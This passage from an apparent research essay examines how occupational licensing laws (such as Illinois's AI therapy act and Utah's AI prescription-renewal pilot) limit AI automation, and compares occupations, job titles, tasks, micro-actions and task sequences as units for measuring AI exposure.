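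Protection for lawyers may not extend to the people who work with them. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* notes that a protected bundle can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. A firm might keep the lawyer who signs a filing but stop hiring paralegals to prepare it.

### What AI may do in a therapist's office

Licensing law can restrict AI in several ways. It may forbid AI to do a task, allow AI to do it if a license holder approves the result, or merely prevent the software from using a licensed title. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which became law in 2025, treats different parts of a therapist's job differently:

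| Task | What a licensed therapist may let AI do |
|---|---|
| Talking with a client about their distress | Nothing |
| Detecting a client's emotions | Nothing |
| Writing a treatment plan | Draft it, if the therapist reviews and approves it |
| Keeping therapy notes | Help, with the client's written consent if it records or transcribes sessions |
| Scheduling and billing | Help |

The therapist remains fully responsible for whatever the AI produces. Companies may not offer AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it, and each violation can cost up to $10,000.

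The act supports using occupations as the unit of study, since it places duties on holders of particular licenses. But an occupation's name alone doesn't show how much of a therapist's job AI may do, because that depends on how long each task takes.

Other states have followed. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont alongside Illinois. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counts six states with laws aimed at AI therapy or mental health chatbots. The six include Utah but not Colorado or Maine, partly because Moen counted only laws he or she could read in an official source.

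Legal chatbots raise a similar question under much older statutes. Georgia's ban on legal advice from nonlawyers could cover a chatbot that tells a tenant what her rights are. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Illinois, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had practiced law without a license when it helped a woman challenge a settlement.

### Approval by a license holder

A rule that requires human approval can weaken over time, as prescribing in Utah shows. State law normally limits prescribing to licensed professionals, but Utah can waive its laws for promising AI products. In January 2026 it let a chatbot called Doctronic renew prescriptions. According to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription and asks about medical history. It then either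 sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the patient to a doctor.

In the first phase, doctors reviewed every renewal, though the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the doctors agreed with 91 percent of the system's recommendations at first and 97 percent after a second review. Yesil cautions that this agreement doesn't show that automated renewals are safe over time. The head of Utah's AI office thought the system had sent too many uncontroversial cases to doctors.

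AI may save most of the time a doctor spends on a task, even if the doctor reviews every recommendation. If a prescription renewal normally takes five minutes and checking the AI's recommendation takes 30 seconds, the doctor keeps the authority and the liability but spends only a tenth of the time. An exposure score that counts the task as safe from automation because a doctor must approve it would miss this time saving.

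Utah's medical licensing board had no say in the decision. Its head told Perrone that members learned of the program from the news, and in March, 11 members asked the state to stop it. He worried, among other things, that the list of 190 renewable drugs included blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops an ulcer. The state has since removed several drugs from the list, but the experiment has grown. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) names three more companies with pilots, and Yesil reports that one of them is moving into first prescriptions for acne.

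Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services directly. Such a law would end doctors' monopoly over some tasks without changing their task list. A license therefore protects work from automation only as long as legislators, regulators and courts want it to.

California's Senate Bill 903 would have required a licensed professional to validate AI-generated advice in mental health care (So, 2026, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*), but the governor vetoed it (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*). AB 489, a California law in force since January 2026, only bars AI companies from using titles or phrases that suggest a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Rules like AB 489 protect the professional title but leave almost all of the work open to software.

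### Clients who go straight to a chatbot

Even a strict ban on AI within a licensed occupation doesn't stop clients from seeking help elsewhere. The Illinois act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and it defines therapeutic communication as occurring "in a clinical or professional setting". The act therefore probably doesn't cover a person asking a general chatbot how to cope with a breakup. Ibarra (2026) reports in *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* that people increasingly turn to chatbots for mental health advice.

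Exposure scores can't detect this kind of loss. Suppose 1,000 tenants a year used to take their questions to lawyers, and 300 of them now ask a chatbot. If each remaining case involves the same tasks in the same proportions, the lawyers' task list and exposure score would stay the same, but their hours on tenants' questions would fall by 30 percent. If the 300 had the easiest questions, the lawyers' remaining work would look harder and less exposed than before, even though they had lost clients.

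However, chatbot use is a poor measure of how much work license holders have lost. Many people who ask a chatbot about a lease would never have paid a lawyer, and some may hire one after learning that they have a case. In England and Wales, where anyone may give legal advice, a license offers little protection against competition from chatbots. In Georgia, a court might one day stop a chatbot from answering legal questions, but it would be hard to keep tenants from using chatbots for this purpose.

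### Adding legal risk to exposure scores

Some researchers have tried to build legal limits into the scores themselves. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, had four language models rate 2,087 work activities from O*NET for AI's technical ability, from 0 to 3, and for the consequences of failure, from 1 to 5. A risk of 4 means a serious danger of litigation, and 5 means that someone could be injured or killed. They then gave each combination an automation score:

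| AI's technical ability | Risk 1 or 2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 | Risk 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, if AI can draft a contract very well, that activity scores 0.7 when the models rate the risk as moderate and 0.3 when they identify a serious legal risk. Each task gets the score of its lowest-scoring activity, on the theory that if one step needs a person, a person stays involved in the whole task. The occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by each task's importance.

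Only 41 of 923 occupations, or 4.4 percent, score 0.6 or more, led by data scientists at 0.71. Just over half score below 0.3. Gao and Huang conclude that risk shields most occupations, but that result depends partly on the caps they chose, which they call heuristic. When they loosened or tightened the caps, the ranking of occupations barely changed, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. The ranking is therefore robust, but it is little help in judging how much stricter or looser laws would matter.

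Gao and Huang also asked 31 experts to check a sample of 100 activities. Where the models disagreed with one another about risk, experts in law and management rated it at 2.86 on average, compared with the models' 2.51. Gao and Huang think the experts gave higher ratings because people, unlike software, can be held accountable. They kept the models' lower ratings because the caps already penalize risk.

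The measure doesn't include licensing law itself. The models rated each activity without information about which occupation performs it, although the occupation often determines whether someone can legally perform it. The scores also don't reflect differences between states, such as in nurse practitioners' power to prescribe.

In 2023, economists at the International Monetary Fund, led by Carlo Pizzinelli, started from Felten's ability scores and reduced them for occupations where AI seems more likely to help workers than replace them. They judged this using O*NET data on factors such as the consequences of mistakes, responsibility for other people's health and the amount of training. By this measure, judges and surgeons are highly exposed but well protected, while many clerical workers are exposed with little protection. The measure reflects some of the reasons states license occupations,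 but not whether an occupation is actually licensed.

### Do licensed workers keep their jobs?

The closest evidence on job loss comes from recessions. *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Job Loss During Recessions?* uses differences in state licensing laws to compare licensed and unlicensed workers before and after two recessions, adjusting for ability. Licensing reduced the rise in unemployment among licensed workers by 0.82 percentage points in the COVID-19 recession and 1.11 points in the Great Recession.

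The paper's explanation is that employers can't legally replace licensed workers with unlicensed ones, but can do the reverse. A nurse who loses her job can work as a receptionist, but a receptionist can't work as a nurse without a license. Some of the benefit may therefore come from licensed workers moving into unlicensed jobs, which would keep them employed without protecting the tasks they trained for. The benefit could also be larger or smaller for AI than for recessions, because recessions reduce spending temporarily, whereas AI offers a permanent and cheaper way to do the work.

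Licenses may help people who already hold them at the expense of those who need a new occupation. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors deregulation, cites a study of industrial robots in which looser licensing offset more than 90 percent of automation's harm to workers' chances of moving up the income ladder. Robots mostly displaced factory workers, few of whom hold licenses, so strict licensing probably hurt them by keeping them out of other jobs. A customer service agent displaced by AI might face the same barrier to becoming a nurse.

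No study appears to have compared licensed and unlicensed workers who do similar tasks, either in how much they use AI or in how many lose their jobs. Comparing nurses with programmers wouldn't show the effect of licensing, because their work differs in too many other ways. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, notes that AI adoption varies widely among occupations with similar exposure and attributes this to differences between workers and workplaces.

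The new state laws allow a better test. Researchers could compare therapists' hours, pay and use of AI before and after 2025 in Illinois and in neighboring states that have no such law. They would also need to survey clients, because therapists' records can't show how many people asked a chatbot instead.

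## What units could replace the occupation, and what would be lost?

A unit that replaces the occupation would ideally describe what people do, mean the same thing from year to year, be easy to count, and connect to data on pay and employment. Occupations meet these criteria well except for the first, because they often describe the work badly. Most alternatives describe the work well but do badly on the other three.

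### Job titles

Every job advertisement has a title, so titles are easy to collect. In *Opening the Black Box of the Matching Function*, Marinescu and Wolthoff (2015) studied more than 60,000 advertisements for jobs in and around Chicago and Washington, D.C. in early 2011. The advertisements came from CareerBuilder.com, then the largest online job board in the United States. The two economists put every title in lower case, removed punctuation and the names of employers and places, and kept the first four words. That left 20,447 distinct titles, compared with 762 SOC codes for the same advertisements.

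About 20 percent of the advertisements listed a wage. Among these, 23 broad occupations explained 17 percent of the variation in wages, detailed occupations explained 39 percent, and job titles explained 91 percent. These percentages are adjusted for the number of categories, because thousands of titles would otherwise explain a good deal of the variation by chance. When Marinescu and Wolthoff shuffled the wages at random, the adjusted percentage for titles averaged zero.

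The adjustment doesn't solve every problem. The advertisements with wages came from only 1,369 firms, which placed an average of nearly nine each. If a firm advertised the same job several times at the same wage, the title would predict the wage perfectly, even if the title meant something else at other firms.

Job titles do better than SOC codes partly because they show seniority and specialty. Senior and staff accountants have the same SOC code, as do sales representatives who visit customers and those who phone them from an office. Words for seniority alone explain about 14 percent of the variation in posted wages within detailed occupations.

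Applicants also seem to treat titles as information about the work. In the paper's later version, Marinescu and Wolthoff (2020) found that within the same detailed occupation, better-paid jobs attracted fewer applicants, which suggests that those jobs demanded more. But among jobs with the same title, 10 percent higher pay brought 7.7 percent more applicants.

But pay is only an indirect test of whether a title describes the work. Titles may make duties look more different than they are, as in the mixed workplaces that Baron and his colleagues studied, or more alike, as in the prestigious occupations that Martin-Caughey studied. Employers can also rename jobs without changing the work.

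Titles are also hard to count. The Current Population Survey gives researchers occupation codes but not titles. Resumes contain titles, but researchers must match each one to an occupation before they can use official pay or employment figures. Achananuparp (2025) found that the SOC labels supplied with one set of resumes were only 63 percent accurate.

### Groups built from O*NET data

Another option is to keep detailed occupations but group them by their O*NET ratings, such as how much an occupation involves coordinating other people's work. *A Task-based Approach to Constructing Occupational Categories* (Manzella, Totty and Benedetto, 2019), a Census Bureau working paper, did this for 485 occupations, using up to 144 ratings.

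They reduced these ratings to five scores with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds a few underlying dimensions in many related measures. The scores roughly represent nonroutine, analytical, manual, interpersonal and routine work. Each occupation falls above or below the median on each score, which gives 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 possible groups. In another version, they first sorted the ratings into five kinds of task based on Autor, Levy and Murnane's work, then calculated one score from each.

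To judge the results, they measured how far each occupation lies from the average of its group:

d<sub>j</sub> = √ Σ<sub>i</sub> (t<sub>ij</sub> − t̄<sub>ig</sub>)²

Here t<sub>ij</sub> is occupation j's value for rating i, and t̄<sub>ig</sub> is the average value in its group g. A shorter average distance means the groups are more uniform.

| Way of grouping | Ratings used | Groups | Average distance, compared with the SOC's 22 groups |
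|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ratings sorted into kinds of task first | 144 | 19 | 4% longer |
| Ratings sorted into kinds of task first | 109 | 25 | 2% shorter |
| Scores found by the method alone | 144 | 31 | 7% shorter |
| Scores found by the method alone | 109 | 31 | 9% shorter |

The improvement closely follows the number of groups. Much of the gain may come from having 31 groups instead of 22, because dividing occupations more finely tends to make each group more uniform. The same caution applies to the paper's finding that the new groups explain 9.6 percent of the pay gap between men and women, compared with about 6 percent for SOC groups.

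Manzella and colleagues also applied their method to the dispute over emergency dispatchers. Dispatchers matched most office workers on four of the five scores, police patrol officers on three and firefighters on two. The researchers nevertheless conclude that dispatchers' work is closer to that of first responders, because dispatchers and police both have high nonroutine scores, which account for far more of the variation between occupations than the routine scores that dispatchers share with office staff. So even with a statistical method, the researchers had to decide which similarities matter most.

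Mealy, del Rio-Chanona and Farmer, in *What you do at work matters*, instead compared occupations by 332 work activities, such as prescribing medical treatment. These are broader than O*NET's task statements, and several occupations can share one. Their measure of similarity between two occupations is

similarity = (sum of s<sub>w</sub> over shared activities) / (number of activities in the longer list)

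where s<sub>w</sub> is 1 divided by the number of occupations that have activity w. Sharing an activity found in only two occupations adds 0.5 to the sum, while sharing one found in 100 adds only 0.01.

Occupations with similar activities formed nine clusters that closely resembled the SOC's groups. This supports the Bureau of Labor Statistics' claim that the SOC classifies occupations by work performed, at least at a broad level. Similarity in activities explained about 9 percent of the variation in how often Americans moved from one occupation to another between 2010 and 2017. Similarity based on a finer list of 2,071 activities explained at most 3.8 percent, so smaller units are not always more informative.

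Researchers can easily match groups like these to wage and employment data, since each group is a set of existing occupations. But grouping occupations this way doesn't separate a public defender from a mergers lawyer, because both are classified as lawyers.

### Tasks and smaller actions

A list of tasks can distinguish those two lawyers, and some researchers divide work even further. *The atomic structure of work* (Gao and Huang, 2026) splits 1,961 O*NET work activities into 15,817 "micro-actions", about eight per activity. Four language models each drafted a sequence of actions, read one another's drafts and voted. Stronger models settled the close votes, and Gao and Huang discarded activities on which the models still disagreed.

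One example is a plumber called to a burst pipe. The official record might list one activity, but the plumber takes down the address, reassures the customer, finds the leak, cuts out the damaged section, fits a new one, tests it and collects payment. A language model could help with the messages and the invoice but couldn't repair the pipe.

Gao and Huang sorted the actions into classes by their wording, then compared the classes' average exposure on their own index, which runs from 0 to 1. Physical work with tools scored 0.05, planning and design scored 0.50, and the other classes fell within a narrow band between them. Frey and Osborne's 2013 probabilities had instead made physical work with tools the most exposed class and planning and design the least, so the classes have remained usable even though their ranking has changed.

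About a third of the actions were generic, such as reviewing, documenting and following up. On average, they also made up about a third of the actions in each occupation. If AI took over these actions, nearly every occupation would change a little, and a ranking of occupations would barely show it. The data contain no durations, so the generic actions may take far more or far less than a third of working time.

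The exposure scores are also less detailed than the actions. Gao and Huang's index rates whole activities, so it can't score the plumber's invoicing and pipe fitting differently if both belong to the same activity. To study employment and pay, a researcher still has to use occupations.

### Sequences of steps

A list of tasks or actions leaves out how each one depends on the others. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as an ordered sequence of steps, each roughly what other economists call a task. A data scientist might define a business question, find the data, build an analysis, draft a report and present it. If AI does the middle three steps in a row, forming what the paper calls a chain, the data scientist may need to check only the report.

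Chaining can make it worthwhile to give AI a step that a person would do more efficiently if that step were considered alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data scientist needs 20 minutes to check a report written by AI, that AI gets the report right 80 percent of the time, and that she repeats the process until it succeeds. She then spends an average of 20 / 0.8 = 25 minutes checking. The analysis takes her 15 minutes by hand. If AI did it as a separate step, with the same success rate and 14 minutes for each check, she would spend an average of 14 / 0.8 = 17.5 minutes checking it. Considered alone, the analysis should therefore stay with her, and the two steps together take 15 + 25 = 40 minutes.

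If AI does both steps and she checks only the report, both have to succeed, and her expected time is

20 / (0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 31 minutes

She saves nine minutes by handing over the analysis as well. If AI got the analysis right only half the time, the chain would take her 50 minutes, so she would do the analysis herself.

To test the idea, Demirer and colleagues combined Eloundou's exposure ratings with Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. They also needed the order of the steps, which O*NET doesn't record. For some business processes they used sequences documented by practitioners, and for O*NET's occupations they had a language model put the tasks in order.

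In both datasets, the steps that people gave to AI were next to each other far more often than chance would produce. This could be because neighboring steps are similar, so AI is good at both. The paper therefore compares similar steps in different sequences, and finds that people are more likely to use AI for a step when they also use it for the neighboring ones. This is better evidence of chaining, although it may also be explained by people in some fields using AI more for every step. AI use was also lower in sequences where the exposed steps were scattered than in sequences with the same share of exposed steps close together.

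However, sequences are even harder to count than tasks. The practitioners' list covers only operational business processes, and one process may span several people's jobs, even though employers pay wages to individuals.

| Unit | Describes the work | Stable over time | Countable | Linked to pay and employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Often poorly | Label yes, tasks less so | Yes | Yes |
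| Job title | Better, especially on seniority | No, employers can rename jobs | Mostly in advertisements and resumes | Where an advertisement posts a wage |
| Group built from O*NET data | No better than the occupations in it | Depends on O*NET's updates | Yes | Yes |
| Task or action | In detail, usually without time | If the wording stays fixed | Rarely | Mostly through occupations |
| Sequence of steps | In detail, with the order | No, firms can reorganize | For some business processes | Not directly |

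### Tasks are conventional too

Someone has to choose how to word tasks and how finely to divide them, though critics of occupations sometimes write as if tasks were natural units. Suppose an occupation has two tasks, reviewing contracts and meeting clients, and AI can do only the first. If the tasks are weighted equally, the exposure score is 50 percent. If the list splits the review into reading the contract and marking its errors, the score rises to 67 percent, though the work hasn't changed. Weighting tasks by the time workers spend on them would remove this problem, but most task lists lack accurate time shares.

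Smaller units also require such choices. When Gao and Huang increased the number of classes from seven to twelve, their class for diagnosis and analysis split into parts whose average exposure ranged from 0.03 for monitoring physical equipment to 0.60 for analyzing data. Words such as "inspect" and "review" had made very different actions look alike.

Employers also decide which tasks go together. A commenter on Gans's essay objected that the organization of work determines where one task ends and another begins, so a task may not be a stable unit to score. Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* models how firms regroup tasks. In the model, a job's wage depends on its most expert task, so having an expert do simple work is expensive. But anyone else who does that work must first understand what the expert has already done.

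Suppose a lawyer costs $120 an hour and a paralegal $40, and a routine document takes either of them an hour to draft. If the paralegal must first spend two and a half hours reading the file, the document costs $140, and the lawyer should draft it. If an AI summary cuts the reading to one hour, the cost falls to $80, and the firm should give the drafting to the paralegal. The task has moved from one occupation to another, even though AI did none of the drafting.

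Gans also imagines a radiologist who reads images and advises other doctors, while a technician oversees the hospital's AI models. If AI takes over reading the images, the hospital could combine advising and oversight in one broad job or keep them as two specialized ones. A study that holds the old occupations fixed could miss much of the effect on pay, because different skills would be valuable in each case. Demirer and colleagues can't predict whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower, because in their model AI makes both broad jobs and handovers between workers cheaper.

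A fixed list of tasks would let researchers see such moves more clearly than a fixed list of occupations, but only if someone regularly recorded who does each task.

### Are occupations real groups?

The sociologists Kim Weeden and David Grusky defend detailed occupations on other grounds. Many sociologists divide workers into a few "big classes". Weeden (2007), in *Class and Earnings Inequality*, lists a typical set: professionals, managers, clerical workers, sales workers, craft workers, operatives, laborers and farmers. Weeden and Grusky argue that such classes are mostly researchers' categories, while detailed occupations are real social groups. Nurses, for example, train together, join nursing associations and need a license to practice, but there is no training or license for professionals in general.

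In *Neo-Durkheimian Class Analysis*, Grusky (2004) traces the argument to Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology who thought occupational associations could bind modern societies together. Weeden and Grusky, in *The shape of social inequality* (ed. Bills, 2005), say that occupations are more likely than big classes to restrict entry, act collectively and give their members a shared identity.

One test measured how closely people's detailed occupations were associated with many individual outcomes, and how much of that association big classes captured. If the classes were the groups that mattered, they should have captured most of it, but two of the best-known class schemes captured only a modest share.

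The test clearly shows that big classes discard information. It is weaker evidence that occupations are real groups, because a long list of categories usually predicts more than a short one, whatever the categories are. Job titles, for example, predict posted wages better than occupations do, but few people would call everyone with the title "senior accountant" a social group.

Erikson, Goldthorpe and Hällsten (2012), in *No way back up from ratcheting down*, criticize the use of detailed occupations to study social mobility. Erikson and Goldthorpe had designed one of the two class schemes that did poorly in Weeden and Grusky's test. The choice of unit can change who counts as mobile. A doctor's daughter who becomes a lawyer has a different occupation from her parent but is in the same big class, so she counts as mobile only if researchers compare occupations.

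On a more practical level, Zhou (2025) says occupation-based classes are popular partly because data on occupations are widely available and have improved, while direct data on class are often lacking. Automation researchers rely on occupations for much the same reason.

Even if Weeden and Grusky are right, members of a social group may do different tasks, as lawyers do. The argument is more useful for predicting how workers will respond to automation. Members of an organized occupation can lobby for laws that keep AI out of their work, as associations once lobbied for licenses, but people who share only a task, such as summarizing documents, have no association to lobby for them.

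### Training, job search and pay

Occupations are also practical for people planning a career. Nursing schools and electricians' apprenticeships prepare people for an occupation, not for a particular mix of tasks. Someone who loses a job also needs to know what jobs people with similar experience usually take next. In *What Occupations Do*, Arbour and Price (2025) found that workers who lose jobs in occupations that lead to many others, such as car repair and mail delivery, find work sooner than those from more specialized occupations.

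Job search depends more on titles. CareerBuilder's users typically searched by job title, and every employer gave one, although few posted a wage. An accountant looking for a senior post would search for "senior accountant" rather than the SOC category "Accountants and Auditors".

Pay depends only partly on occupation. Arbour and Price report that differences between occupations' average wages account for 29 percent of wage inequality in the United States. They then compared the same people's pay before and after a change of occupation, using survey data on about 75,000 workers who had changed employers. By this measure, the occupation itself accounts for only 3 percent of inequality. Most of the difference reflects who enters each occupation.

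The average wage of lawyers therefore describes lawyers accurately, but it is a poor guide to how much a particular paralegal would gain by becoming one. The same caution applies to job titles, since senior accountants may earn more partly because they are more experienced. The 3 percent is also an average effect for each occupation, so if jobs within an occupation differ as much as their titles suggest, moving to a particular job could change someone's pay by much more.

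### Data from workers, reported by occupation

Researchers can use both tasks and occupations as units by collecting data on tasks and then reporting them by occupation, which keeps the link to official statistics. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, built software that finds O*NET tasks in job advertisements, along with wages, skills and occupation codes. They applied it to more than 155 million advertisements and published monthly data for occupations, states and industries from 2015 to 2025.

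A researcher could use such data to see whether employers are asking paralegals to do less document review, years before O*NET updates its list of tasks. But employers leave routine duties out of advertisements, and software that looks for O*NET's tasks will miss new tasks that aren't on the list.

Interviewing workers, as TaskNet did in six occupations, avoids some of these problems. Gans recommends measuring how much time each task takes before and after people adopt AI, and the quality of the remaining work and how intense it feels. Interviewing the same workers repeatedly would also show when a task moves from one occupation to another.

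The published results could include the spread within each occupation as well as the average. In the invented example of contract and trial lawyers, half the lawyers had an exposure of 0.82 and half 0.44. An ordinary table would report only the average:

| Published figure for lawyers | Value |
|---|---:|
| Average exposure | 0.63 |
| Standard deviation | 0.19 |
| Share of lawyers above 0.7 | 50% |

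With all three figures, a reader could still attach the occupation's wages and employment, but would also know that the average describes hardly anyone.

The main obstacle is the cost of interviewing enough workers. Interviewing 100 people in each of the SOC's 867 detailed occupations would take 86,700 interviews, while the Current Population Survey covers about 60,000 households a month. Even then, an estimate that half of lawyers are highly exposed would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A cheaper survey could interview many people in large, varied occupations such as lawyers, and far fewer in occupations such as roofing, where AI can do little of anyone's work.
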